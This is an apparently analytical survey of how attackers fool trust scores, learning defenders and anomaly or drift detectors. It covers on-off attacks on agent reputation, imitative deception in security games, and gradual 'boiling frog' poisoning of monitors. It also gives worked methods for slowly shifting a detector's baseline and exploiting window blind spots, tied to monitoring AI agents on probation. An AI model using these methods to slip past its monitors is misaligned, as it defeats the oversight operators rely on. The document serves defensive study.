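*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) tested groups of ten agents that each included three attackers. The attackers worked honestly on the first 30 of 100 programming tasks, then began submitting corrupted answers. A small language model estimated the quality of each answer, so the agents' reputations could keep updating without an answer key. Across eight versions of this attack, the best existing method solved between 78% and 82% of the tasks. The researchers' own system, which also checks each new answer before deciding how much weight to give it, solved between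 79% and 83%.

These attacks did little damage, since the best existing method averaged about 80% across a wider set of groups with no attack. But this is weak evidence for continuing trust, because the agents didn't discuss their answers, so the attackers couldn't try to persuade the seven honest agents. Also, in one of the eight versions, the best existing method was a simple majority vote that ignored reputation.

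*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested how quickly continuing updates to trust catch an attacker. The simulation had 19 honest agents and three attackers, and trust determined which agents received tasks. The attackers behaved well until round 30. The system then took 2 rounds to remove the attacker that corrupted all its work, 11 rounds to remove one that stayed honest 30% of the time, and 20 rounds to remove one that stayed honest 40% of the time.

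An on-off attack mixes good and bad behaviour to protect the attacker's reputation. It is an old problem in reputation systems for people. In this case, the system removes an agent when its average anomaly score over five recent tasks reaches 0.65. An attacker that spoiled two tasks in every five, evenly spaced, would probably stay below that limit, although its reputation would still suffer.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes trust rise slowly and fall sharply. Its agents write code together, and some turn malicious when they encounter a trigger. An agent's trust score is the evidence of its good behaviour divided by all the evidence about its behaviour, with bad actions counting much more than good ones. The system isolates any agent whose score falls below 0.3, and it blocked more than 86% of the malicious behaviour.

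The published update rule doesn't discount old evidence, so a patient attacker can exploit it. If one bad action counts as much as ten good ones, and the agent's starting score is ignored, an agent with 10 good actions falls below the 0.3 limit after three bad ones, but an agent with 100 good actions stays above it until the 24th. AWS's rolling window has an advantage here because older good behaviour drops out of the score.

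### Trust earned on the wrong task

An attacker can also build its record on work that has little to do with the planned attack. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studied a system that assigns each task to the agent it rates most trustworthy for that skill. When an agent has little experience with a skill, the system uses evidence from related skills. The study used published results from 14 agents and added an attacker that had a perfect record on note-taking tasks but could not do phone tasks.

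Suppose the attacker has completed $B$ note-taking tasks without a mistake and has failed $n$ phone tasks. Each note-taking result counts $\beta$ times as much as a phone result. By their formula, its estimated success rate on phone tasks is

$$\frac{\beta B}{\beta B + n}$$

Before the attacker has tried any phone tasks, $n$ is zero and the estimate is 100%, whatever the values of $\beta$ and $B$, so a single note-taking task is enough to win the phone work. The system's loss, where 0 means choosing the best agent every time, rose from 0 to 0.94. Limiting the number of easy tasks or the amount of borrowing didn't help, because neither term affects the estimate until the first failure.

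Continuing updates would eventually help, but a longer record gives the attacker more time. With Xia and Wang's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, an attacker with one note-taking task on its record drops to 9% after its first failed phone task, while one with 24 drops only to 71%.

The only defence that worked was to stop borrowing evidence for any agent that had never attempted the skill in question, which reduced the loss to zero. Xia and Wang warn that an attacker can get around this with some effort, for example by deliberately failing a few phone tasks so that the borrowing resumes. The separate tiers in *The Digital Apprentice* avoid the problem, while AWS's single score is fully exposed to it.

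## Attackers who imitate a different opponent while a security system learns

An attacker can mislead a defender who studies past attacks to decide what to guard. Researchers have analysed this using Stackelberg security games, which are mathematical models in which a defender has fewer guards than targets. The defender first commits to a probability of guarding each target, called its coverage. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then chooses a target without knowing where the guards will be that day.

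*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports that Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service used scheduling systems based on security games. In these games, the defender has to know how much the attacker values each target to find the best coverage. If it doesn't know, it can try to learn this from the attacker's behaviour. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of wildlife rangers, who look for signs of poaching and adjust their patrols. Poachers can mislead the rangers by choosing where to leave those signs.

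### A lie about two targets

In Gan and colleagues' example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. If it fails, both sides get 0.

If the defender guards A with probability $c$ and B with probability $1-c$, the attacker expects $3(1-c)$ from attacking A and $c$ from attacking B. These are equal when $c = 3/4$, which is the defender's best coverage. The attacker then has no preference between the targets, and the defender can make the attacker prefer A by guarding it very slightly less. An attack on A succeeds one time in four, so the defender's expected payoff is −1/4 and the attacker's is 3/4.

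A defender who doesn't know the attacker's values can find this coverage by gradually guarding A more until the attacker switches to B. An honest attacker switches when coverage of A reaches 75%. Suppose the attacker switches at 50% instead, as if it valued both targets equally. The defender then settles on guarding each target half the time. The attacker returns to A, which an attacker with equal values might also do, and gets 3/2. The defender gets −1/2, so the lie doubles both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss.

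The attacker gives up some payoff by lying while the defender is still learning. When the defender tries guarding A 60% of the time, for example, the attacker could get 1.2 by attacking A but has to attack B for 0.6 to keep up the lie. Gan and colleagues leave out this loss because they expect the learning to be short compared with the time the learned coverage stays in use. That seems fair here, since the lie earns an extra 0.75 in every later round.

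### Why the best lie teaches the defender nothing

Guarding each target half the time is the defender's maximin strategy, the coverage that minimizes its loss from the worst possible attack. The defender could have calculated this strategy from its own losses without observing any attacks.

Gan and colleagues call a full set of values for the targets an attacker's type. They prove that an attacker that can imitate any type can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy gives every target some protection but none of them full protection, every optimal imitation leads the defender to it.

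The proof shows that the attacker can reach this outcome and that no lie can get it a better one. It typically does this by pretending that the game is zero-sum, meaning that it gains exactly what the defender loses. The defender's correct response to such an opponent is the maximin strategy. When that strategy partially protects every target, it makes all the targets equally attractive to the type of attacker being imitated. The real attacker can therefore attack the target it really prefers without revealing the lie.

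To do better, the attacker would need its chosen target to have less coverage than the maximin strategy provides. An attack there would then leave the defender with less than its maximin payoff. A defender who correctly predicts the target would never choose coverage that low, because it could get more by ignoring what it had learned and playing the maximin strategy.

This argument also implies that a deceived defender does no worse than one that never tried to learn, as long as the attacker keeps up the imitation. The groups of AI agents in the last section had no such protection, and a manipulated warm-up left them much worse off than they would have been with no trust scheme.

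### Lies in other kinds of game

Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds, also describe negotiations, contracts and pricing. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, studied followers who choose whom to imitate from a finite list of types. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower pretend to have any payoffs. They prove that the follower can bring about an outcome if and only if it gives the leader at least its own maximin payoff.

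The follower makes a threat by behaving as though it would respond to every leader strategy except one in the way that hurts the leader most. The leader then settles on the remaining strategy, provided it gives the leader at least its maximin value. A crude threat could expose the follower, because no real set of preferences would produce those responses. Birmpas and colleagues therefore give an algorithm, practical even for large games, that constructs fake payoffs leading to the same outcome.

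The example amounts to a negotiation between a leader and a follower. The follower can walk away and get a payoff of, say, 0.1. If it cooperates, it gets 1 when the leader makes a concession and 0 otherwise. The leader gets 1 only if the follower cooperates without a concession. With an honest follower, the leader concedes 10% of the time, which is just enough to secure cooperation, and gets 0.9 on average. If the follower pretends that walking away is worth 1, the leader can do no better than concede every time. The follower's payoff then rises from 0.1 to 1, and the leader's falls from 0.9 to 0.

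The follower doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs beforehand. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the follower can find which false preferences benefit it most by presenting different ones and observing the leader's responses. The number of trials grows only moderately with the size of the game. On an online platform, the follower could run these trials through fake accounts, so that the leader thinks it is dealing with many people.

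*Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) extends the analysis to games in which the players make several moves in turn. The maximin payoff still determines which outcomes a lie can produce if the leader can commit only to definite moves, but the conditions are stricter if the leader can randomise.

A follower's lie can even help the leader when the two share some interests. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Gan, Xu and colleagues describe, the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, so the leader can safely cooperate and both players get −1 instead of −2. A defender can't expect much help of this sort from an attacker.

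### Deciding beforehand how to use the evidence

The defender in the two-target example always plays the best coverage for the type it thinks it has found. The attacker's lie works because this is predictable. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender instead commit to a policy, which specifies a coverage for every type it might find, and choose that policy knowing that the attacker may lie.

Suppose the evidence points to guarding each target half the time, but the defender guards A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would attack B, so an imitator must do the same. This earns the imitator 0.51, less than the 0.75 it could get by being honest.

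The defender has to choose its adjustments carefully. Gan and colleagues give the example of taking one percentage point off B's coverage whatever the defender learns. This removes the incentive for the lie, but it backfires when the attacker is honest. With 75% coverage on A and 24% on B, attacking A is worth 0.75 to the attacker and attacking B is worth 0.76. The attacker therefore chooses B, and the defender loses 0.76, more than it would have lost to the original lie.

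Adjusting only the half-and-half coverage doesn't solve the problem either. An attacker could pretend that A is worth 1.01 instead of 1. The defender would then guard A about 50.2% of the time, and the attacker would still get 1.49. A good policy therefore has to consider all possible types together.

Gan and colleagues give an algorithm for doing this when the list of types is finite. They first shift the payoffs so that none is negative. For each attacker type, they then divide the defender's payoff under a policy by the payoff the defender would get if the attacker were honest. The policy's score is the lowest of these ratios. They use ratios because no policy can get more than the maximin payoff from an attacker who really is zero-sum. If they scored policies by their lowest payoff instead, believing everything would seem as good as any other policy.

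The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a share to aim for, such as 90%.
2. Calculate the defender's best payoff against each type if the attacker is honest, and sort the types from highest payoff to lowest.
3. Go down the list. For each type, find the lowest coverage of each target that would preserve 90% of the honest payoff and give no earlier type a reason to imitate this one. Use these levels to set the coverage for that type and the target it will attack.
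4. Check whether the finished policy achieves 90% for every type. If it doesn't, no policy can, so try a lower share. If it does, try a higher one.

Under the resulting policy, every attacker type does best by behaving honestly. The algorithm is efficient because security games have a simple structure. Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard for Stackelberg games in general, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

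In the paper's example, a well-chosen policy recovers nearly all of the payoff lost to deception. Rangers protect two conservation areas from a poacher, whose payoffs depend on which of two equally likely price levels holds on the black market. If the rangers believe whatever the poacher's behaviour suggests, their expected payoff is 0. They also get 0 if they ignore the evidence and use the single best patrol for both price levels. With a well-chosen policy they get 0.2475, compared with 0.25 against an honest poacher.

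Gan and colleagues simulated random security games, typically with 100 attacker types, 50 targets and 10 guards, and found that the benefit of accounting for manipulation depended on which types the defender thought possible. When all the types were random, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. When the types always included a zero-sum attacker, whose gains are the defender's losses, a defender who ignored manipulation did much worse, while the optimal policy sometimes recovered nearly all of the payoff the defender would get if the attacker behaved honestly. The zero-sum type is natural to include because attackers often want to destroy or steal exactly what the defender most wants to keep.

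Gan and colleagues propose a simpler policy for defenders who have no list of attacker types. The defender uses the learned coverage but makes tiny random adjustments, which determine which of several equally attractive targets the imitated type would attack. An honest attacker is indifferent between these targets, but one imitating another type can no longer count on attacking the target it actually prefers. In the simulations that included the zero-sum type, this policy usually did better than ignoring manipulation and worse than the optimal policy.

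### If the attacker stops imitating

These defences assume that the attacker continues the imitation after the defender has finished learning. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might earn more by going back to acting on its real preferences. They leave this out because switching back would reveal the deception and complicate the game.

The assumption matters a great deal to the defence, but it doesn't affect the original lie, because an attacker with equal values might attack A anyway. When the defender guards A 50% of the time and B 49%, the imitator is supposed to attack B and accept a payoff of 0.51. If it stops imitating and attacks A, it gets 1.5, the same as before the defender adopted the policy.

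An attacker who intends to switch can also mislead the defender in a more damaging way. Suppose it moves from A to B as soon as the defender guards A 10% of the time, as if B were worth nine times as much. The defender settles on guarding A 10% of the time and B 90%, expecting to lose only 0.1 per attack, and the attacker then strikes A.

| Attacker's behaviour | Coverage of A and B | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
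|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75%, 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Pretends to value both equally | 50%, 50% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Same lie, against the adjusted policy | 50%, 49% | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Same lie and policy, then switches to A | 50%, 49% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Pretends to care little about A, then switches to A | 10%, 90% | 2.7 | −0.9 |

In the last row, the defender does worse than if it had ignored the evidence and guarded each target half the time. The maximin payoff no longer limits the damage, because the defender has predicted the wrong target. This attacker is much like the invoice forger. It shows little interest in A until the defender has moved the guard away.

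The defender could respond to the surprise by restoring A's coverage, so the attacker might get only one round at 2.7. The attacker also gets just 0.1 per round while pretending under the final coverage. The plan therefore suits an attacker who needs only one success or faces a defender who reacts slowly.

A better policy can't remove this risk entirely. With one guard and two targets, any coverage other than half and half gives one target less protection than the maximin strategy would. To benefit from what it has learned, the defender must accept some exposure to an attacker who changes its behaviour.

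### Deception over several rounds

Nguyen and colleagues studied attackers who can change their behavior from round to round. Their games last two or three rounds, and in each round both sides choose their actions simultaneously. The defender updates its beliefs about the attacker's type after every attack. The attacker can therefore accept a worse result early on to mislead the defender later, but it has nothing to gain from pretending in the final round.

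The results are averages over 220 randomly generated games per setting. Attackers lied more when there were more targets. They lied less when the defender had enough guards to cover most of the targets or was already fairly sure of the attacker's type. A defender that assumed attackers never lie suffered a significant loss, but one that planned for lying avoided most of it.

Even an attacker that can plan ahead doesn't necessarily lie. Nguyen and colleagues also considered a small game with two targets, one guard and two attacker types, in which the defender announces its coverage before each round. They proved that this game has an equilibrium in which the attacker always acts on its real preferences, but they haven't shown that the result extends to larger games.

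Another way to discourage lying is to react slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider attackers who care less about payoffs that are further away. Suppose each round's payoff is between 0 and 1, and the attacker values a payoff in the next round at $\gamma$ times the same payoff now. If the defender waits $D$ rounds before using any observation, the future benefit of a lie is worth at most

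$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \gamma^{D+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

A rational attacker won't sacrifice more than this limit to tell the lie. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of 44 rounds brings the limit below 0.1. For a more patient attacker with $\gamma = 0.99$, the delay must be about 690 rounds. The defender also needs a learning method that tolerates the small lies that remain, which Haghtalab and colleagues provide.

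Delay helps less when the attacker loses almost nothing by pretending. The invoice forger gives up very little by waiting, because the clerk would have caught the forgeries anyway.

If the attacker is perfectly patient, the defender may have to use its evidence very sparingly. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result about a seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer. A patient buyer will refuse high prices to appear poorer, so the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price every time. The paper shows that this case is unusual. In randomly generated games between a leader, like the seller or defender, and a follower, like the buyer or attacker, the probability that the leader can benefit from learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows.

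In their proof, the leader plays its best fixed strategy in every round except the last, and uses what it has learned only then. Imitating another type would hurt the follower in each of the earlier rounds and could help it only in the last, so in a long enough game the follower behaves honestly. The proof requires a group of types whose best responses to the fixed strategy differ from those of all types outside the group. The leader must also be able to commit to waiting, because a follower who expected the leader to use the evidence sooner would have more reason to lie.

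Without that kind of commitment, an information gap can persist. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) analyses two equally rational players who each choose a long-term strategy, only one of whom knows the game fully. In some games, no equilibrium gives the less informed player what it could have earned by knowing the game and committing to a strategy first. Either the informed player's actions never reveal enough, or the informed player would have had a reason to hide the information if the other player were going to use it.

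The value of a longer observation period also depends on how much the other side can misrepresent itself. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, studied a leader who sets incentives over $T$ rounds for a follower with a limited budget for acting against its immediate interests. If the follower has no such budget, the leader's total loss from not knowing the follower's type grows only as fast as $\log T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, the total loss does too, and watching for longer doesn't reduce the average. Better measurement doesn't solve this, because a leader who can distinguish two similar types will treat them differently, which gives one of them a reason to imitate the other.

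## Shifting what a monitoring system treats as normal

An outsider can also mislead an anomaly detector, which learns from past data what normal behaviour looks like and raises an alarm when something differs too much from it. Companies use these detectors because they can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But normal behaviour changes as customers come and go and software gets updated, so many detectors keep learning from new data, and usually nobody checks that data first. Anyone who can send data to such a detector can therefore influence what it treats as normal.

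Operators may take a lack of alarms as a sign that a system is safe to leave alone. At AWS's third tier, people review little besides anomalies. *The Digital Apprentice* demotes an agent when its inputs become too unfamiliar, which requires some measure of what is familiar. A month without alarms may mean that nothing unusual happened, or that what the detector treats as normal has gradually changed to include activity that would have set it off a month earlier.

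### Dragging the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can do this to one of the simplest detectors. It turns each event into a point. A web request, for example, becomes a list of how often each three-character sequence occurs in it. The detector keeps track of the average of these points, called the centre, and raises an alarm when a new point $x$ is more than a distance $r$ from the centre $c$. With a memory of size $n$, each new point moves the centre by $1/n$ of the distance between them:

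$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack that currently lies outside the radius. It can add points but can't change old ones. Its best strategy is to send a point exactly $r$ from the centre, in the direction of the planned attack. The detector accepts it and the centre moves by $r/n$, so the next point can be slightly further out. After $i$ such points, the centre has moved $i/n$ radii, and Kloft and Laskov prove that no other choice of points moves it faster.

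Suppose a detector watches the size of a company's invoices. Its memory is 100 invoices, the centre is €1,000 and the radius is €500, so it raises an alarm above €1,500. A forger who has registered as a real supplier wants to get a forged invoice for €3,000 past it. The forger first sends a genuine invoice for €1,500. This moves the centre to €1,005, so the next genuine invoice can be for €1,505. If no other invoices arrive, the centre reaches €2,500 after 300 such invoices, and the detector accepts the forgery without ever having raised an alarm.

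Changing which data the detector discards doesn't help much. If it drops a random old point each time, the centre moves at the same average speed. If it drops the oldest point, as a strict rolling window does, a similar calculation shows that the first $n$ attack points move the centre about 1.7 radii, because the ordinary points that held it in place are dropped first. A third rule preserves variety by replacing the stored point most similar to the new one. Kloft and Laskov tested this rule on real web traffic, with 250 ordinary requests in memory and 20 attacks from a toolkit that security testers use. Every attack eventually got through, and none required the attacker to replace more than 35% of the memory, or about 88 requests.

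The requests that move the centre can be harmless. Kloft and Laskov suggest hiding the text needed to move it in a part of the request that the web server should ignore. The server then behaves normally, while the detector still learns from the text.

### How the attacker's share limits the damage

An attacker rarely supplies all the data. Suppose it supplies a share $v$, and the rest is ordinary data that still averages out at the original centre. If the centre has already moved $D$ radii, each attack point pushes it $1/n$ of a radius further, while each ordinary point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The expected movement per point is therefore

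$$\frac{v - (1-v)D}{n}$$

The centre stops moving when this is zero, which gives

$$D = \frac{v}{1-v}$$

The attacker can move the centre by about 0.05 radii with 5% of the data, 0.25 radii with 20%, and a full radius with 50%. In the invoice example, a forger with a 5% share can raise the centre only to about €1,026, however long the attack continues.

This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's theorem, which also gives the expected distance after $i$ points in total, including the ordinary ones:

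$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-v}{n}\right)^i\right]\frac{v}{1-v}$$

At a 5% share, the centre moves 95% of the way to its limit after just over $3n$ points. Kloft and Laskov simulated 500,000 points with a memory of 100,000, and the results followed the formula.

On real web traffic, the 20 kinds of attack lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so a limit of 0.05 radii would only narrowly stop the closest one. Rearranging the formula shows that an attacker needs a share $D/(1+D)$ of the traffic to move the centre a distance $D$. For these attacks, that share ranges from 5.5% to 15.2%. An attacker with 5% of the traffic would fail with all of them, while one with 10% would succeed with five. Kloft and Laskov tested the prediction on an attack on Microsoft's web server that should need 15.2%. It succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the data and failed at 14%.

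The derivation assumes that the detector accepts all ordinary data. As the centre moves, though, some ordinary points end up outside the radius. If the detector rejects them, they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose that the detector return to an earlier safe state and stop learning whenever its false-alarm rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$. The expected movement is then at most

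$$\frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

They found 0.5% to be a practical value for $\alpha$. For an attacker with a 5% share, that value raises the limit from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, right at the distance of the easiest attack. To measure the false-alarm rate reliably, the operator has to hold new data back for perhaps a day before the detector learns from it.

An attacker's influence depends on their share of the data behind a particular judgement, which may be much larger than their share of all data. One supplier might send 1% of a company's invoices, but if the detector learns a separate normal range for each supplier, that supplier provides all the data for its own range. Similarly, an attacker may account for a large share of the alert history that Elastic's triage agents consult for a particular rule, especially if that rule rarely fires. A limit on each source's share works only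 if it also applies to the data behind each judgement.

### The boiling frog attack

The best-known experiments on gradual poisoning are from 2008 and 2009. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested an anomaly detector on traffic from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector received measurements of 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 sets of measurements a week. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. It kept four patterns and raised an alarm when these patterns left too much of the traffic unexplained.

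The attacker controlled one hub and wanted to flood one route with traffic without setting off the detector. During the week before the flood, it sent extra traffic along that route, adding more when the hub was already busy. This made traffic on the route vary more. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which models normal traffic using the patterns that account for most of its variation. Those patterns shifted towards the route, so the detector treated much of the flood as normal.

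Without the extra traffic, the detector missed 4% of floods. Increasing traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled this rate, and an increase of 10% raised it to 24%. The attacker did even better by starting small and adding 5% more each week, which gave it a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the boiling frog strategy, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up.

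*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compared attacks that grew at different speeds. Weekly growth of 5% or 15% greatly increased the miss rate within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to do the same but was harder to notice. A short, fixed probation period might therefore protect an operator from the slowest attacks, unless the attacker started before the period began.

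*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a detector that is harder to poison. It replaces ordinary PCA with a version that uses a measure of variation much less sensitive to extreme values, and it sets the alarm threshold differently to match. In Nelson's comparison across 144 possible target routes, the two detectors performed about equally well on clean data. When the attacker added 10% extra traffic, the ordinary PCA detector became much worse and the new one only slightly worse. Ordinary PCA was especially weak on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, where it left little traffic unexplained even with clean data. The new method had no such weak routes.

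This kind of defence works because the poisoned data are unusual and in the minority. It would probably help less against a supplier who provides most of the data used to set its own normal range.

Some detectors may also be naturally hard to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that neural network detectors that keep learning during operation in industrial control systems were more robust to poisoning than detectors in other fields. This may be because the readings in a plant are physically related. An attacker who wants to shift what counts as a normal tank level may also have to send matching pressure and flow readings.

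### Harmless lookalikes and deliberate false alarms

An outsider can corrupt a learning system with data that people have labelled correctly. Nelson tested this on a spam filter called SpamBayes using "pseudospam", emails that resemble the attacker's later spam but are harmless enough for the user to keep. After the filter had learned from these emails as legitimate mail, it also misclassified more of the ordinary spam. Checking the labels wouldn't have prevented this, because the pseudospam really was harmless.

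The forger's genuine invoices with new bank details work in the same way on a model that learns from the clerk's decisions. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava sets out to estimate the smallest number of harmless samples an attacker would need to get a given attack accepted. An operator could use such an estimate to judge how realistic the attack is, since a forger could easily arrange five genuine invoices but probably wouldn't find 5,000 worth the trouble.

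An outsider can also make the system treat ordinary activity as suspicious. In Nelson's dictionary attack on a spam filter, the attacker sends emails containing a huge list of ordinary words. The filter learns to associate these words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail that contains them. With an inbox of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter unusable.

The likely response is to turn the filter off, which also suits a spammer. Kloft and Laskov describe the same risk for anomaly detectors, which operators may abandon after too many false alarms. Similarly, after weeks of pointless alarms about an AI agent, an operator might reasonably decide that the monitor is too sensitive and relax it just before the real attack.

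### Provoking a system into retraining

Many systems use concept drift detectors to decide when to retrain. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) call drift caused by an attacker adversarial drift, and point out that it differs from ordinary drift in three ways. It affects only the malicious cases, it depends on the model in use because the attacker has studied that model, and it is meant to make the model fail. Standard drift detectors don't take any of these differences into account.

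Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, consider an outsider who fakes a change, or "drift", in a data stream. The fake data can make a system adapt when it shouldn't, or delay its response to a real change. They report that existing drift detectors can't tell real drift from fake.

The usual retraining procedure makes the first possibility worse. Drift detectors typically issue a warning when the data start to change, and the system then saves recent data and trains a replacement model in the background. If the change continues, a second signal makes the system switch to the replacement. An outsider who triggers the warning and keeps sending fake data therefore supplies part of the replacement's training data, which might leave the system worse off than if it had no drift detector.

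Even when retraining does no direct damage, it can be expensive because somebody has to label new examples to check whether the drift is real. Sethi and Kantardzic note that repeated false alarms also make people lose trust in the detector. An outsider might use false drift to keep restarting the observation period for an agent on probation, or to get an operator to dismiss the next warning as another false one.

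Retraining can't help if an attacker knows enough about ordinary data to imitate it perfectly, because the attack and the ordinary cases then overlap and no model can separate them with the measurements it has. The operator has to find something new to measure, such as where an invoice came from. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that defenders should try hardest to avoid this situation, even if that makes the system slightly easier to evade. A team can recover from an evasion that leaves a visible difference in the data. Their system detected adversarial drift that standard methods missed, and needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

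### Changes that drift detectors can't see

A careful outsider can avoid triggering a drift detector. Most of these detectors compare recent data with data from an earlier period, called the reference window. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) worked out exactly which changes this comparison misses. Those changes depend on how the detector chooses its windows. The table assumes that the recent window is a week long and that the detector updates continuously.

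| What the detector compares with the latest week | Changes it misses |
|---|---|
| The week before | Any pattern that repeats every week |
| A fixed reference period | Any pattern that repeats every week and has the same average as the reference period |
| All earlier data | Any early changes, if the data then stay at the average of that early period |

To illustrate the first row, suppose all of an outsider's requests arrive on Mondays. Every seven-day window contains exactly one Monday, so any two windows look alike, even though Mondays are very different from Tuesdays. A more sensitive statistical test wouldn't help, because the two windows contain the same mix of data.

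Hinder and colleagues confirmed this with artificial streams of 1,000 data points. When a pattern repeated every 100 points, a detector that compared two neighbouring windows of 100 points missed it, and so did one that compared the latest 100 points with a fixed reference window of 100. A fixed reference window of 150 caught it, because 150 points don't contain a whole number of repetitions. Across all their tests, the theory correctly predicted what each detector would miss, with one exception.

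Operators sometimes create these blind spots on purpose. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network where demand changes at weekends. A detector with one-day windows raised alarms about the weekend changes, while one with one-week windows mainly detected the leak. The longer window suits leaks because they don't follow a weekly pattern, but an attacker could learn the pattern and time their actions to fit it.

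If the attacker starts sending Monday requests after monitoring begins, the first Monday will look like a change, so the pattern has to be there from the start. The attacker could arrange this by sending harmless requests every Monday throughout probation and then replacing them with attacks that look the same to the detector. The operator would see a steady weekly pattern before and after the promotion.

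Because the blind spots are narrow, an operator can defend against them fairly easily by running several detectors with different window lengths, which together miss only the changes that all of them miss. Hinder and colleagues also describe detectors that look for any change inside a single window, which don't have these blind spots. But an operator who updates a detector in batches, say once a week, creates a new blind spot, because a change can begin and end within one batch.

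### Agents that fail before the alarm

If a monitoring system never updates its baseline for normal behavior, an outsider cannot shift that baseline, but slow changes can still escape detection. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied this in four simulated robots. Each had a world model, a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and the robot's action. If the predictions suddenly become much worse, something has probably gone wrong. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the robot's velocity readings that grew by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ per step for up to 700 steps. The detectors compared the prediction errors with a fixed baseline from the normal steps.

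Hong found a sharp threshold in the rate of growth, below which the detectors almost never triggered and above which they almost always did. For the HalfCheetah robot, the threshold ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings. A larger and more accurate world model didn't lower the threshold. This is because the detector measured each error relative to the model's usual errors, and a better model made both the errors and their normal variation smaller.

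Hong also tried an error that swung above and below the true reading every 100 steps. None of the detectors caught it, even at the largest size tested, 0.5. Hong attributes this to the swings canceling out over each cycle, and says an adversary could design a disturbance to do this.

One of the comparisons behind this finding, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, is misleading because the two errors differed greatly in size. The steadily growing error had reached 7 by the end of a full run, and it raised the power of the prediction-error signal to about 200 times its normal level. The swinging error never exceeded 0.01 and had no visible effect. The result at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is more convincing because, in three of the four robots, the most sensitive detectors could catch a growing error that reached only about 0.2 or less.

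When the error grew by 0.05 per step, the one-legged robot, Hopper, fell over after 25 steps on average. None of the detectors raised an alarm, because they needed about 50 steps of data to do so. Hopper is unusually fragile and fell in about half the runs even with almost no added error. The more stable robots didn't show this pattern. But an agent that makes payments could be similarly fragile. If its first wrong payment is large enough, the damage will be done before a monitor that needs 50 payments can recognise a problem.

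Hong did not test language-model agents or a real adversary, so the specific thresholds are of little use for judging an invoice agent. But the study shows that a monitor's speed matters as well as its accuracy. An operator should compare how long the monitor needs with how long the agent would take to do serious harm. Hong recommends outside supervision where the monitor needs longer.

### Short and long memories

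A detector with a short memory adapts quickly, but this also lets an outsider quickly shift what it treats as normal. Kloft and Laskov compared detectors that remember a fixed number of data points with detectors that remember all of them. If an attacker controls all new data and a detector that remembers everything starts with $n$ points, the attacker needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ points to move the detector's centre by $D$ radii.

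| Distance the centre must move | Attack points, fixed memory | Attack points, unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 0.18$n$ | 0.20$n$ |
| 1 radius | $n$ | 1.7$n$ |
| 3 radii | 3$n$ | 19$n$ |
| 5 radii | 5$n$ | 147$n$ |

The unlimited memory is much safer against attacks that are far from normal. It makes almost no difference in the top row, which matches the hardest of the 20 web attacks, unless the detector has already collected a lot of data.

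That large collection also makes the detector slow to adjust to real changes. Suppose inflation raises a company's typical invoice amount. A detector with a memory of 1,000 invoices moves halfway to the new level after about 700 more. A detector that has 100,000 invoices in memory and discards none needs another 100,000 to move as far. Until then, it may flag valid invoices, and the staff may learn to ignore its alarms.

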